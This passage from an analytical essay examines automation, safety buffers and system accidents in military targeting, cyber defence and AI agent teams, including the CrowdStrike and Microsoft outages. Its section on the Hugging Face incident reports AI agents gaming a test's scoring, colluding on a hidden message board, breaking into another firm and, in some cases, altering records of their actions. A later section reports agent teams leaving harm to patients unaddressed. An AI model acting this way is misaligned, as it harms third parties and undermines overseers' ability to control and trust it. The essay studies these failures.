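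Semafor's sources blamed people, not AI. Reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. An early analysis reported in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* similarly concluded that a chatbot such as Claude had apparently not played a decisive part. According to *Newsweek* in November 2026, other press accounts cite American officials who also blame ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

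*Outlook India* reported in September 2026 that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. According to *The Next Web*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. Retired general David Petraeus also believes a person made the final decision, but this is his own assessment, not an official finding.

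Even if that is true, a person who approves a target by looking at the same old record that put it on the list is not checking it independently. This would be a common-mode failure, in which one outdated entry causes both the software and its human reviewer to make the same mistake.

One reason to blame speed is that a slower process might have given somebody time to find the analyst's note or ask for a new photograph. But the error was years old, and planners could have checked a fixed site before the war began. Speed and the outdated record could both have contributed, since such a record does harm only when someone acts on it, and a faster process lets people act on more of them. Only records of how long reviewers spent on the site, and what they looked at, could show how much speed mattered.

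The US government has not published such records. In July, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Trump administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released the Pentagon's findings, although an American official said the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reported in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that investigators had been interviewing service members since March and that the Pentagon had delayed a separate intelligence review.

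In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target. Lawmakers again demanded the findings of the Pentagon's investigation in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth when they would be published. According to *Newsweek*, the Pentagon had still not released them by November 26, so there is no official account of whether Maven proposed the school as a target, who reviewed it, or whether anyone asked for a current photograph.

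## Automated cyber defence and AI agents

The defenders of a computer network can't postpone an intrusion the way planners can usually postpone an air strike on a building. If each infected machine infects one more every minute, the number doubles every minute, growing from one to about 1,000 in ten minutes and a million in 20. A defender who needs half an hour to read an alert and phone a manager will probably lose every machine the attack can reach.

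AI adds to this pressure, because attackers can use it too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published after the company's AI agents broke into another firm, calls for safeguards that "operate at the speed of the AI agents themselves".

### From detection to response

Falcon, a product of the American security company CrowdStrike, is a typical automated defender. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), it works roughly like this:

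1. A program called a sensor runs on each computer and records events such as programs starting and files changing.
2. The sensor compares these events with signs of an attack, using built-in AI models and detection rules that CrowdStrike sends out over the internet.
3. If it finds a match, it can stop the program or keep a malicious file off the disk.
4. It also sends data to CrowdStrike, whose engineers use the data to write new rules for all customers.

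The third step doesn't need anyone's approval. The sensor loads early when the computer starts, because some malicious software does too. It runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can observe and block almost anything, but a fault there can crash the whole computer instead of a single program.

### Where networks are tightly and loosely coupled

Updates are probably the tightest connection, since one supplier can change millions of computers within minutes. Unrelated organizations, such as a hospital and an airline, may therefore fail at the same time because they bought the same product. Automatic blocking also leaves little slack. If a new rule wrongly classifies a payroll program as an attack, every sensor with that rule will block the program, and an enemy who understood the rule could trigger it on purpose.

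In other ways, networks are more loosely coupled than most of the systems Perrow studied. Organizations can keep offline copies of their data and programs, which an error on the live network can't reach. They can divide a network so that a fault in one part stays there. They can also restore a computer that has failed, so many cyber errors, unlike a missile launch, can be reversed. But a hospital may not be able to wait while its computers are restored.

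### The CrowdStrike failure

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike sent out new detection rules that crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers crashed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, but these included many at airlines, banks and hospitals.

The fault dated from February, when CrowdStrike added a way to detect attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. The file defining this feature listed 21 pieces of information that a rule could examine, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch did no harm for five months because every rule accepted any value for the 21st, so the sensor never had to read it. One of the new rules in July required a particular value for it. The sensor tried to read the missing item, went past the end of the list in memory, and crashed the computer.

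The mistake had passed several checks. CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st place, as the earlier rules did. The feature also passed a stress test, and the first few sets of rules worked normally on customers' computers. Before each release, another program checked the rules against the definition file, so its results were reliable only if the sensor supplied all 21 pieces of information. This was a common-mode failure, because none of the checks compared the definition with what the sensor supplied.

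AI did not cause the crash. CrowdStrike describes the rules as separate from the sensor's AI models, so the case is evidence about automatic updates rather than AI judgment.

### A quick correction that came too late

CrowdStrike released the faulty file at 4:09 a.m. UTC and replaced it 78 minutes later, at 5:27. That was fast for a company that had to notice a worldwide failure, find the cause and send out a new file, but an average of about 109,000 computers crashed per minute in that time.

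Replacing the file protected the computers that had not yet crashed, according to CrowdStrike's *Technical Details on Today's Outage*. Computers running Linux or macOS were never at risk because they don't use that file.

Most of the crashed computers could not download the corrected file, because the sensor crashed them again each time they started. Technicians had to start these computers in a special mode and delete the faulty file by hand, often after looking up a recovery key for an encrypted disk. If each repair took 15 minutes, 8.5 million repairs would have taken more than two million hours. On July 29, ten days after the crash, CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again, which was within the normal weekly variation.

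Stopping the spread took 78 minutes, but undoing the effects took days. A faster response would have prevented some crashes, but it would not have sped up any of the repairs.

CrowdStrike now releases new rules to a small test group and then to larger groups, watching for crashes before each expansion. Customers can also choose when and where to install them. If the first group in July 2024 had contained 1 percent of the computers that crashed, and the company had stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. A short wait would have been enough to reveal the problem, since the computers crashed almost immediately.

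The drawback is that customers in the last group remain exposed to a new kind of attack for longer. CrowdStrike created these updates to respond to new attacks without changing the sensor's code, and a long wait would defeat that purpose.

The company blamed a "confluence" of the miscount, a missing safety check in the sensor and a gap in its tests. That sounds like Perrow's description of a system accident. But its engineers understood the problem quickly, and they had not applied staged release, a well-known precaution, to these rules. High-reliability theorists could fairly call that omission poor practice. Leveson and colleagues would add that the sensor's design let a small fault in a data file stop the whole computer.

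### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. Each had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code, and OpenAI intended each to work alone.

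The agents were less isolated than OpenAI assumed. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report from the evaluation organization METR, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 joined the attack.

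Many of these agents had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI reports that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway, and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They believed that a grader would check how they had obtained the code. OpenAI had not included that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

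The attack grew within a day. Early on July 11, one agent found a way to extract data from Hugging Face, another confirmed that it worked, and hundreds dropped other projects to join. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90 percent took part. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognized that this was outside their task but joined because they thought it would help the group. OpenAI describes a case in which one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's system, and another then told it to go ahead and gave it a six-minute deadline.

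The broken isolation was so important because it let agents share their discoveries. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one in 1,000 chance of discovering a certain attack. If they are isolated, an average of 1.2 agents will have it. If they share what they find, there is a 70 percent chance that at least one discovers it and all 1,200 get it, for an average of about 840. Tests of single agents would not reveal this difference, because each agent's own ability is the same in both cases.

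OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams had seen agents using a message board in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know the board existed. Their repairs happened to erase it, but the tests resumed and agents had set up a new one by July 8. Hugging Face cut off the intruders on July 13. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company connected its agents' activity to Hugging Face the next day, a week after the attack had ended.

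### System accident or purposeful behavior

Perrow's theory explains how 700 agents came to act together and attack another company. The test contained impossible tasks, OpenAI ran it with fewer safeguards than its public products have, the isolation didn't work, and a warning failed to reach the right people. None of these alone would have led to the attack. The connection between the agents was also unplanned and largely invisible to the people in charge, which is close to the definition of interactive complexity.

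The theory is less helpful in explaining what the agents did once they were connected. When one route was blocked, they looked for others and shared them, which a stuck relief valve cannot do. Of the agents whose records Wijk and colleagues examined, at least 20 percent showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7 percent altered it on a small scale.

Multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards, as with the listeners on the aircraft carrier, makes sense only if the safeguards fail independently and by chance. The calculation is worthless against agents that search for the weak point in each safeguard and tell each other about it. Scharre's description of an enemy who studies a system to exploit it fits these agents better, although nobody had sent them to attack Hugging Face.

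The coupling seems to have been accidental and the attack purposeful. High-reliability theory explains part of the delay, since an organization preoccupied with failure would have passed on the May observation. OpenAI also attributes some of the behavior to training, where it had unintentionally rewarded similar cheating. This resembles Ding's argument that the causes of an accident often lie in development.

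OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information. The three researchers spent only six days on site and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. But the researchers had more than 1,000 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, so the main findings are probably sound.

### The outages of November 2026

Within a week in November 2026, failures hit Microsoft 365, American air traffic, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. Officials found no link between them, though the timing looked suspicious. In ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026), Secretary of State Marco Rubio calls the failures "completely unrelated". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and vice chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, also saw no sign of an attack.

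Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, linked the NSA's outage on November 17 to security patching. AI had recently helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, and authorities had urged everyone to fix them. Clayton told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026).

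The NSA spoke of scheduled routine maintenance, which sounds less urgent. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that a source confirmed Clayton's explanation, but it was still unknown whether AI or a person had found the flaw. AI may therefore have contributed indirectly to this outage, and there is no evidence that it caused the others.

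The affected network carries classified messages between NSA employees. *NSA Down* (Skinner and Miller, 2026) cites an American official who said that critical work continued because the agency has several layers of backup. The agency had an obvious reason to say this, but Matishak's source agreed. Logging in put the most strain on the recovering network, so managers had employees arrive at different times. Perrow expected improvised buffers like this in loosely coupled systems. The network appeared to be working again by November 20, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

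### Microsoft's cascading failure

The Microsoft outage is a better example of a system accident than the NSA's, although it did not involve an attack and Microsoft said AI did not cause it. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) describes the company's preliminary findings.

In July, Microsoft updated the servers that direct traffic to its e-mail service. The update contained a hidden defect that could make a server stop responding under heavy load. On November 12, nearly 14 percent of the servers' capacity was out of service for an unrelated reason, which left the others with about 16 percent more work each. An earlier problem had moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging program, onto the same servers. When the busiest part of the American day began, servers started to fail.

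Software automatically sent the traffic from failed servers to healthy ones. This normally keeps a service running, but here it overloaded the healthy servers and they failed too. In less than two hours, more than 80 percent of the servers had stopped responding, so the same traffic would have put more than five times the normal load on each remaining server. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault kept them from working. Engineers needed about three hours from the first urgent alert to establish that servers were overloaded because others had failed, not because traffic had increased. When they restarted servers, many failed again as soon as traffic returned.

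Staged release did not prevent this. Microsoft had introduced the update over several weeks and seen no problems for more than three months. Its load tests had used only older, weaker hardware, on which the defect was less likely to appear. Staged release works well for a fault like CrowdStrike's, which appears immediately, but much less well for one that needs a rare combination of conditions.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) emphasises the defect more, stating that the other conditions were within normal limits and would have been harmless without it. By that account, better testing could have prevented the outage. But the defect had also been harmless until the other conditions coincided, and the automatic rerouting turned a local failure into a global one.

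### Whether faster patching trades one risk for another

Installing a patch quickly reduces the risk of an intrusion but raises the risk of an outage, because every patch changes a working system. Suppose an unpatched flaw creates a 0.1 percent chance per day of an intrusion that would cost $10 million. Installing the patch at once has a 2 percent chance of causing a $1 million outage, and five days of testing would lower that to 0.5 percent. Waiting adds $50,000 to the expected loss from intrusions and saves only $15,000 in expected outage losses, so patching immediately is better. If the daily chance of an intrusion is 0.01 percent, waiting adds only $5,000, and testing first is better.

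AI helps attackers find flaws, which makes waiting to patch more dangerous. It also helps defenders find them, and then many patches arrive together. On the day of the NSA outage, American authorities were urging organizations to install another patch, for a flaw in the programming language Java that a security company had found with the help of AI. Warner said that organizations were under pressure to make such fixes "immediately, often all at once", on systems that could not easily cope with so many changes.

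When organizations all patch at once, their patches can also fail at the same time. Customers and technicians can cope more easily if one bank's patch fails on Monday and another's on Thursday than if both fail together. For this reason, the best delay before patching may be slightly longer for a whole country than for a single firm.

So far, the evidence suggests that fast patching is usually worth the disruption. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that the work on PHP led to limited outages and delays, while a successful intrusion can permanently expose secrets. However, nobody can measure the benefit directly, because prevented attacks, unlike outages, are invisible.

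### Mistaking an accident for an attack

An automatic response is most likely to provoke another state if it acts outside the defender's own network. CrowdStrike's sensors and Microsoft's rerouting affected only their own systems and their customers', so foreign governments had no reason to retaliate. Software that struck back at the apparent source of an intrusion would be more dangerous. Attackers often work through other people's computers, so the software could hit a neutral country's hospital or a rival that had done nothing.

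The November outages show how easily accidents can look like an attack. Several important systems failed within days of each other, much as separate false reports reached American commanders on one night in 1956. Clayton said that officials always ask first whether a foreign state is responsible. They had time to investigate, and the administration gave its clearest denial on November 17, five days after the Microsoft outage began. A program that treated several simultaneous failures as proof of an attack would have raised a false alarm much sooner.

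Even a real intrusion may not come from a state. If the OpenAI agents had broken into a foreign ministry instead of Hugging Face, its officials could have spent a week suspecting a rival government while OpenAI didn't yet know its agents were responsible.

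## Buffers that can act in time

After the November outages, officials had days to establish that no foreign state was responsible. An air defence crew may have less than a minute, so it can use only buffers that are already in place. The main buffers differ widely in how fast they act and what a force gives up to have them.

| Buffer | What triggers it | How fast it acts | What it costs | How it fails |
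|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each shot | Every proposed shot | Before the shot, at human speed | Seconds per target | The person approves without checking, or too many targets come at once |
| Supervision with a stop control | A person notices an error | Seconds to minutes after the error | Trained staff and a working link | The person is too slow, or the enemy jams the link |
| Automatic halt | A reading crosses a preset limit | Usually within seconds | Lost protection when it stops wrongly | It shares the system's fault, or the enemy sets it off |
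| Limits on area, time and ammunition | Nothing, since they apply from launch | No delay | Shorter reach and fewer targets | Many weapons each use up their full limit |
| Staged release of software | A fault appears in the first units | Days or weeks | Other units wait for improvements | The first units never meet the conditions that expose the fault |
| Agreement or hotline | A rule made in advance, or a call | Minutes to days for a call | Freedom of action | Neither side believes the other |

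### Human approval of each shot

The American C-RAM system (counter-rocket, artillery and mortar) protects bases by shooting down incoming rounds. Its radars track each round, and its software marks a no-fire zone around every friendly aircraft. Scharre writes that the system could in theory do the whole job alone. But before each engagement, an operator has to confirm that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The operator doesn't aim the gun but has to press a button before it can fire.

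This loosens the coupling between one shot and the next, because a wrong shot no longer leads automatically to another. It also limits the rate of fire. If an operator needs three seconds per target and 25 rounds arrive within 30 seconds, the system can engage only ten of them.

Approval helps only if the operator has independent evidence to check the target against, and the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had none.

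An incident from the Kosovo war shows approval working under extreme time pressure. In April 1999, an American weapons officer was steering a guided weapon by the infrared camera in its nose, toward what headquarters believed was a Serbian radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture cleared and showed what looked like a church steeple. Nine seconds later, the officer decided to turn the weapon into an empty field. The officer had enough time because the camera supplied new evidence and the field was a safe place for the weapon, whatever the building was.

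### Supervision with a stop control

By 2016, at least 30 countries had defensive systems with a faster mode, in which the weapon fires unless a person stops it. That person may be slow to act. On the USS Gettysburg, the order to cease fire took almost five minutes.

Scharre points out that crews usually sit on the same ship or base as these weapons. The crews control the weapons by cable and can disable them by hand if the software stops responding. Someone supervising a drone remotely has only a radio link and the drone's own software. An enemy who broke into that software could make the drone attack the wrong targets and lock out the supervisor at the same time, which would be a common-mode failure.

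Designers also have to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact. Scharre describes three options. A "fail-safe" weapon attacks only targets that a person has already approved, and defends itself only by jamming or other non-lethal means. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself. A "fail-deadly" one may look for new targets and attack them.

The enemy can jam the link, and so partly decides when the human buffer disappears. Scharre thinks the fail-dangerous option might be justified because it is so limited. But the patrol drone in the imagined strait incident was following such a rule when it fired the first shot. His better idea is to keep the approving person in a crewed aircraft nearby. Sending a picture of a target and getting back a yes or no takes little bandwidth, and jamming-resistant links can carry that much over short distances.

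### Automatic halts

A program can halt a weapon faster than any human supervisor could, just as an automatic five-second pause halted trading in the E-mini market. The hard part is deciding how much evidence of a malfunction should trigger the halt.

Suppose a warning sign appears, and *p* is the probability that the system is malfunctioning. Let *M* be the harm if a malfunctioning system keeps going and *A* the harm if a working system stops. Halting is better when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*A*, or when *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *M*). For a broker, an unnecessary halt might do one unit of harm and a runaway program 99, so it should halt once the chance of a malfunction exceeds 1 percent. For a ship that may be under missile attack, an unnecessary halt might do nine units of harm and a malfunctioning system one. The ship should keep firing until a malfunction is 90 percent likely,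 and by then the software may have hit several wrong targets.

An enemy who learned what triggers the halt could also set it off just before attacking. Designers can reduce this danger by making the halt switch the weapon from automatic fire to human approval instead of turning it off. This lowers *A*, so the halt can trigger on weaker evidence. The crew must know which mode the weapon is in, though, and the Patriot crew that hit the F/A-18 may not have known.

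### Limits on area, time and ammunition

Limits on a weapon don't depend on anyone noticing an error. Scharre shows this by comparing radar-hunting weapons that share the same sensor and targeting software, and asking what happens if the software mistakes friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

The HARM, an American radar-seeking missile, flies for about four and a half minutes and can search only a small area, so its operator has to launch it at a known or likely radar. It can hit at most one wrong target, and the operator can then stop launching. The Harpy can also hit only one, but it searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours, so it is more likely to find something to hit by mistake. A reusable drone might stay up for eight to 24 hours and could fire every missile it carries at wrong targets. If a person had to approve each of the drone's attacks, the damage would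 be about as limited as with the HARM.

Suppose that once every 30 minutes, on average, the faulty software comes across something it would wrongly attack. A HARM has about a 14 percent chance of making such an attack during its flight, and probably less in practice because it searches a small area. A Harpy has a 99 percent chance. A drone that carries four missiles and flies for eight hours will almost certainly fire all four at wrong targets.

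The differences grow with the number of weapons. A commander who fires 20 HARMs one at a time can stop after the first mistake. Twenty Harpies already in the air may be impossible to recall and could hit 20 wrong targets, while 20 of the drones could hit 80.

These limits make weapons less useful militarily. The Harpy is useful because its operators don't need to know where the radars are, and a shorter flight would take away much of that advantage. Some limits are also more dependable than others. False navigation signals might lead a drone across a boundary that exists only in its software, but they can't increase the number of missiles it carries. Limits cap the damage but don't prevent the first mistake, which may be enough to start a war.

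### Staged release of software

Testing before release can't find every error. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has in some cases reduced to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at those low rates it would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors. NASA reduced the errors in the space shuttle's software to almost none, but the shuttle had only about 500,000 lines, and teams of engineers worked through them at great expense.

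A military could give new targeting software to a few units first, as CrowdStrike now does with its detection rules. If the update introduces a fault, units still running the old version won't have it, so part of the force would keep working.

The method is much weaker against rare faults, as Microsoft's outage showed. Units in peacetime also don't face an enemy trying to fool the software, so the worst faults may appear only after every unit has it.

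### Hotlines and agreements between rivals

During the false alarm of 1983, Soviet leaders could have called the Pentagon on the hotline the two governments set up after the Cuban missile crisis. Scharre doubts that a call would have helped, because the Americans would have denied an attack whether or not they had launched one.

A hotline is more useful when a false message would harm the caller's own side. If a government reports that its drones have malfunctioned and invites its rival to shoot them down, the rival has a reason to believe the report, because the government is giving up the drones. The call would still come too late to stop the first exchange of fire between automated systems, but it might prevent a second.

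Agreements can take effect sooner because the two sides make them in advance, but each side needs a way to check that the other is complying. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors checked compliance with a Cold War treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. No comparable instrument exists for AI. Researchers still can't examine a model and prove to everyone's satisfaction how it will behave. Even nuclear agreements are in trouble, since New START, which limited American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

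Fujimoto and Benz suggest that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures as another tool, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation instead of agreed cuts. Rivals could also agree on conduct they can observe from outside. If both sides of the strait promised to keep armed drones 20 miles from each other's coast, each could check this with its own radar, without inspecting the other's software. The distance would also give both sides some time to react to a drone that strayed.

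### The proposal to restrict autonomous weapons

If no single buffer is dependable, the organization that uses them matters more. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) reports a suggestion from Scharre's book *Army of None* that only a high-reliability organization can safely use autonomous weapons. Dietterich extends this to all high-risk uses of AI and adds that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it have no chance of achieving high reliability.

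His example is face recognition. At 15 public events, police in South Wales used it to find 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants, but 2,451 of its alarms, or 91 percent, were false. A police force could probably handle this by having people check every alarm, but an officer who gets the same alarms from a body camera while facing someone who may be armed could not wait for a check.

An air defence crew with one minute to decide is in much the same position as that officer. Applied literally, Dietterich's rule would therefore forbid autonomous weapons in many situations where speed is the main reason for wanting them. This seems too strict for a ship under missile attack. If a human crew would be too slow to stop the missiles, a somewhat unreliable automatic defence may still save more people than it kills. The rule is more convincing for offensive weapons, since a commander can usually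 choose not to use them.

Both men had an encouraging example in the US Navy. According to AIhub's *Robust human organizations* (2019), a later version of Dietterich's essay, the Navy overhauled the training of Aegis crews after the Vincennes shot down the airliner, and adopted many high-reliability practices. But the Gettysburg was also an Aegis cruiser, and the Navy blamed that ship's accident partly on too little joint training. A military evidently has to maintain these practices long after the accident that prompted them.

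The Navy's SUBSAFE program has lasted longer. Scharre reports that the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years. In the 40 years after the program began, the Navy lost only one, which SUBSAFE had not certified. Better submarines must account for some of this large improvement. But in 2016 Scharre called it "effectively impossible" to hold all autonomous weapons in many countries to the same standard. He noted that Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents than American ones, and feared that militaries would treat autonomous weapons as safe because they are precise.

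The proposal would thus restrain the countries that are already the most careful. That would be worthwhile if they have the most weapons, but it would not protect them from a careless rival.

### High reliability in wartime

War weakens most of the conditions under which the Berkeley researchers saw organizations succeed. An enemy looks for weaknesses, new AI models may arrive faster than crews can learn the models' faults, and every check takes time, which the enemy may exploit.

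Some safety gaps exist before any war begins. Steen, Håheim-Saers and Aukland (2023), in *Military unmanned aerial vehicle operations through the lens of a high-reliability system*, studied Norway's military drone units through regulations, accident reports and interviews with pilots. They found weaknesses in how pilots reported safety problems and no rules on how much rest pilots must have. The Norwegian Air Force also regulates the drones it operates, whereas civil aviation gives these roles to separate bodies. Its safety manual allows a risk of certain accidents up to 10,000 times higher for drones than for crewed military helicopters. A higher limit makes sense when nobody is on board, but a falling drone can still hit people or another aircraft. Norway could correct most of this in peacetime with ordinary rules and with little loss of military capability.

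The lack of a safe state is harder to correct, and it affects some weapons much more than others. An operator can decide not to launch a radar-seeking missile, and a drone can return to base. A missile defence has no such safe option, because holding fire does not stop the incoming missile. High reliability is therefore easiest to achieve in weapons that can wait, including those that target people on foot. Scharre notes that people run slowly enough that the time needed for a person to approve a shot hardly matters.

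### Errors in teams of AI agents

Dietterich hoped that AI systems would become useful members of a high-reliability organization. They would watch for near misses, notice when the human team became complacent, and have the power to halt operations. Today's AI agents could attempt much of this, but teams of them have their own organizational problems. In *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared teams with individual agents on 12 tasks. The teams were better at achieving business goals but behaved less as their developers intended.

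Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. In one experiment, agents had to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average, but no program could do both. In a test group of 100 patients, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to catch at least 27 of them. Treating those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 comes to $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

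Some agents worked alone, and others worked in teams of one manager and eight programmers. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for those written by agents working alone. With two of the weaker models, the gap was five points or less. But in a second experiment, on recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of any model. So a military could not have predicted how a team would behave from the ability of its members.

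Diffusion of responsibility seems to have been the main cause in the sepsis experiment. Each programmer kept to its own part, so teams tested the finished program less often. When an agent did notice that patients would be harmed, it was more likely to ignore the problem or leave it to someone else. Differences in testing, discovering harm and trying to fix it statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap. The evidence from the news experiment was weaker, with a consistent link for only one model.

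Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did giving them a group chat. In the sepsis experiment, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety was not enough either. In the best remedy, the manager wrote a safety specification for the whole system, and one agent became the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program.

This result is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley group's observation that anyone on a carrier who notices a problem owns it. Sailors follow that rule with the help of years of training and shared habits, which an instruction to a new team of agents evidently doesn't replace. The result fits Sagan's warning about social shirking better. However, Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, and their agents didn't have to face an enemy or keep up with a battle.

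A named lead is one kind of central check, and two other groups have measured how well central checks contain errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. Relative to a single agent, teams amplified errors 17.2 times when their agents worked independently and 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the agents' work.

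These figures estimate the extra work that coordination failures cause, not the number of wrong results. Teams failed at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a single agent. The amplification score also did not significantly predict performance once Kim and colleagues controlled for other features of the teams. Central coordination used 285 percent more computation than a single agent, so in a fast conflict the check might itself be too slow.

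In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed a single error through six common systems for running agent teams by giving the first agent a plausible but outdated notice about where some data was stored. In five of the six systems, every agent eventually relied on the notice, even in some teams that had a reviewer. In two systems with a central manager, the manager was a good barrier against errors that began with a worker, which reached only 10 to 16 percent of the agents, but an error that began with the manager reached all of them.

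Their mathematical model has a threshold similar to the one for rival forces. β is the chance that an agent picks up the error from a colleague's message in one round, and δ is the chance that an agent drops it. The error initially grows if βρ is greater than δ, where ρ measures how closely the team is connected. If ten agents all read each other's messages, ρ is 9. If nine workers exchange messages only with a manager, ρ is 3. With β at 0.1 and δ at 0.5, the error spreads through the first team, where βρ is 0.9, and dies out in the second, where βρ is 0.3.

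When Xie and colleagues fitted this model to their data, δ was never above 0.025, so the agents hardly ever corrected themselves. Delay also made correction harder. An intervention at the second step had to undo one round of contaminated work, while an intervention at the sixth step had to undo almost four rounds.

A military that uses such teams should therefore give its safety lead direct access to the original evidence, because a lead who reads only the manager's summary will repeat the manager's mistakes. Testing the members separately is not enough. *Beyond Component Testing (2026)*, a review of research on testing agents, finds that individually competent agents can still block each other or switch back and forth between plans, and that existing tests cannot certify how they will behave together.

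### The pressure to remove buffers

Scharre expects competition to push militaries toward speed. When one side automates to act faster, the other automates to keep up, and the pace of battle rises until neither has time for the checks it started with. He calls the possible result a "flash war".

A simple example shows why both sides might remove a human check even though both would regret it. Suppose that when a country removes the check, it gains 3 and its rival loses 3, but each also loses 2 from the accidents that follow. If only one country removes the check, it gains 1 and its rival loses 5. If both remove it, the advantages cancel out and each loses 4. Each country does better by removing the check whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither removed it.

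The outcome depends on how much the accidents harm the country that causes them. If that harm rises from 2 to 4, the country no longer benefits from removing the check, even against a rival that has removed its own. This is the best reason to think that militaries will keep some buffers without any agreement. Commanders don't want weapons that might attack their own troops. Scharre compares a weapon that has stopped obeying commands to a mad guard dog, which gets in its owner's way even if it never bites. After the first Patriot shootdown, the Army kept its Patriots on standby, accepting that they would be slower to respond.

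Commanders have a stronger self-interest in preventing mistakes that harm their own country's forces than in preventing mistakes that kill foreign civilians or alarm a rival government, yet the latter may be the ones that start or widen a war. Accidents are also rare, so a commander can benefit from speed for years before one happens.

Still, militaries can often keep an approval step without losing much speed. If a drone takes 20 minutes to reach a radar, a five-second approval adds less than half a percent to the time. The pressure to remove that step is real mainly in missile defence, electronic warfare, cyber defence and close fighting between drones, where the whole exchange may last only seconds.

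### American rules on weapon autonomy

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but leaves open what is appropriate. It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop.

Several of its other requirements are buffers. The 2023 version requires a weapon to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended or, if it can't, to stop or ask an operator. Developers must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and test it again after changes. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review, which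 makes sense because their crews have so little time.

The directive is a department policy, not a law, and it has always allowed the deputy secretary to waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The AI strategy of January 2026 created a board to waive requirements, which could presumably waive the directive's testing rules. The strategy's 30-day target for adopting new AI models also leaves very little time to retest a weapon against an enemy who adapts, so a program manager may have to choose between missing the deadline and asking for a waiver.
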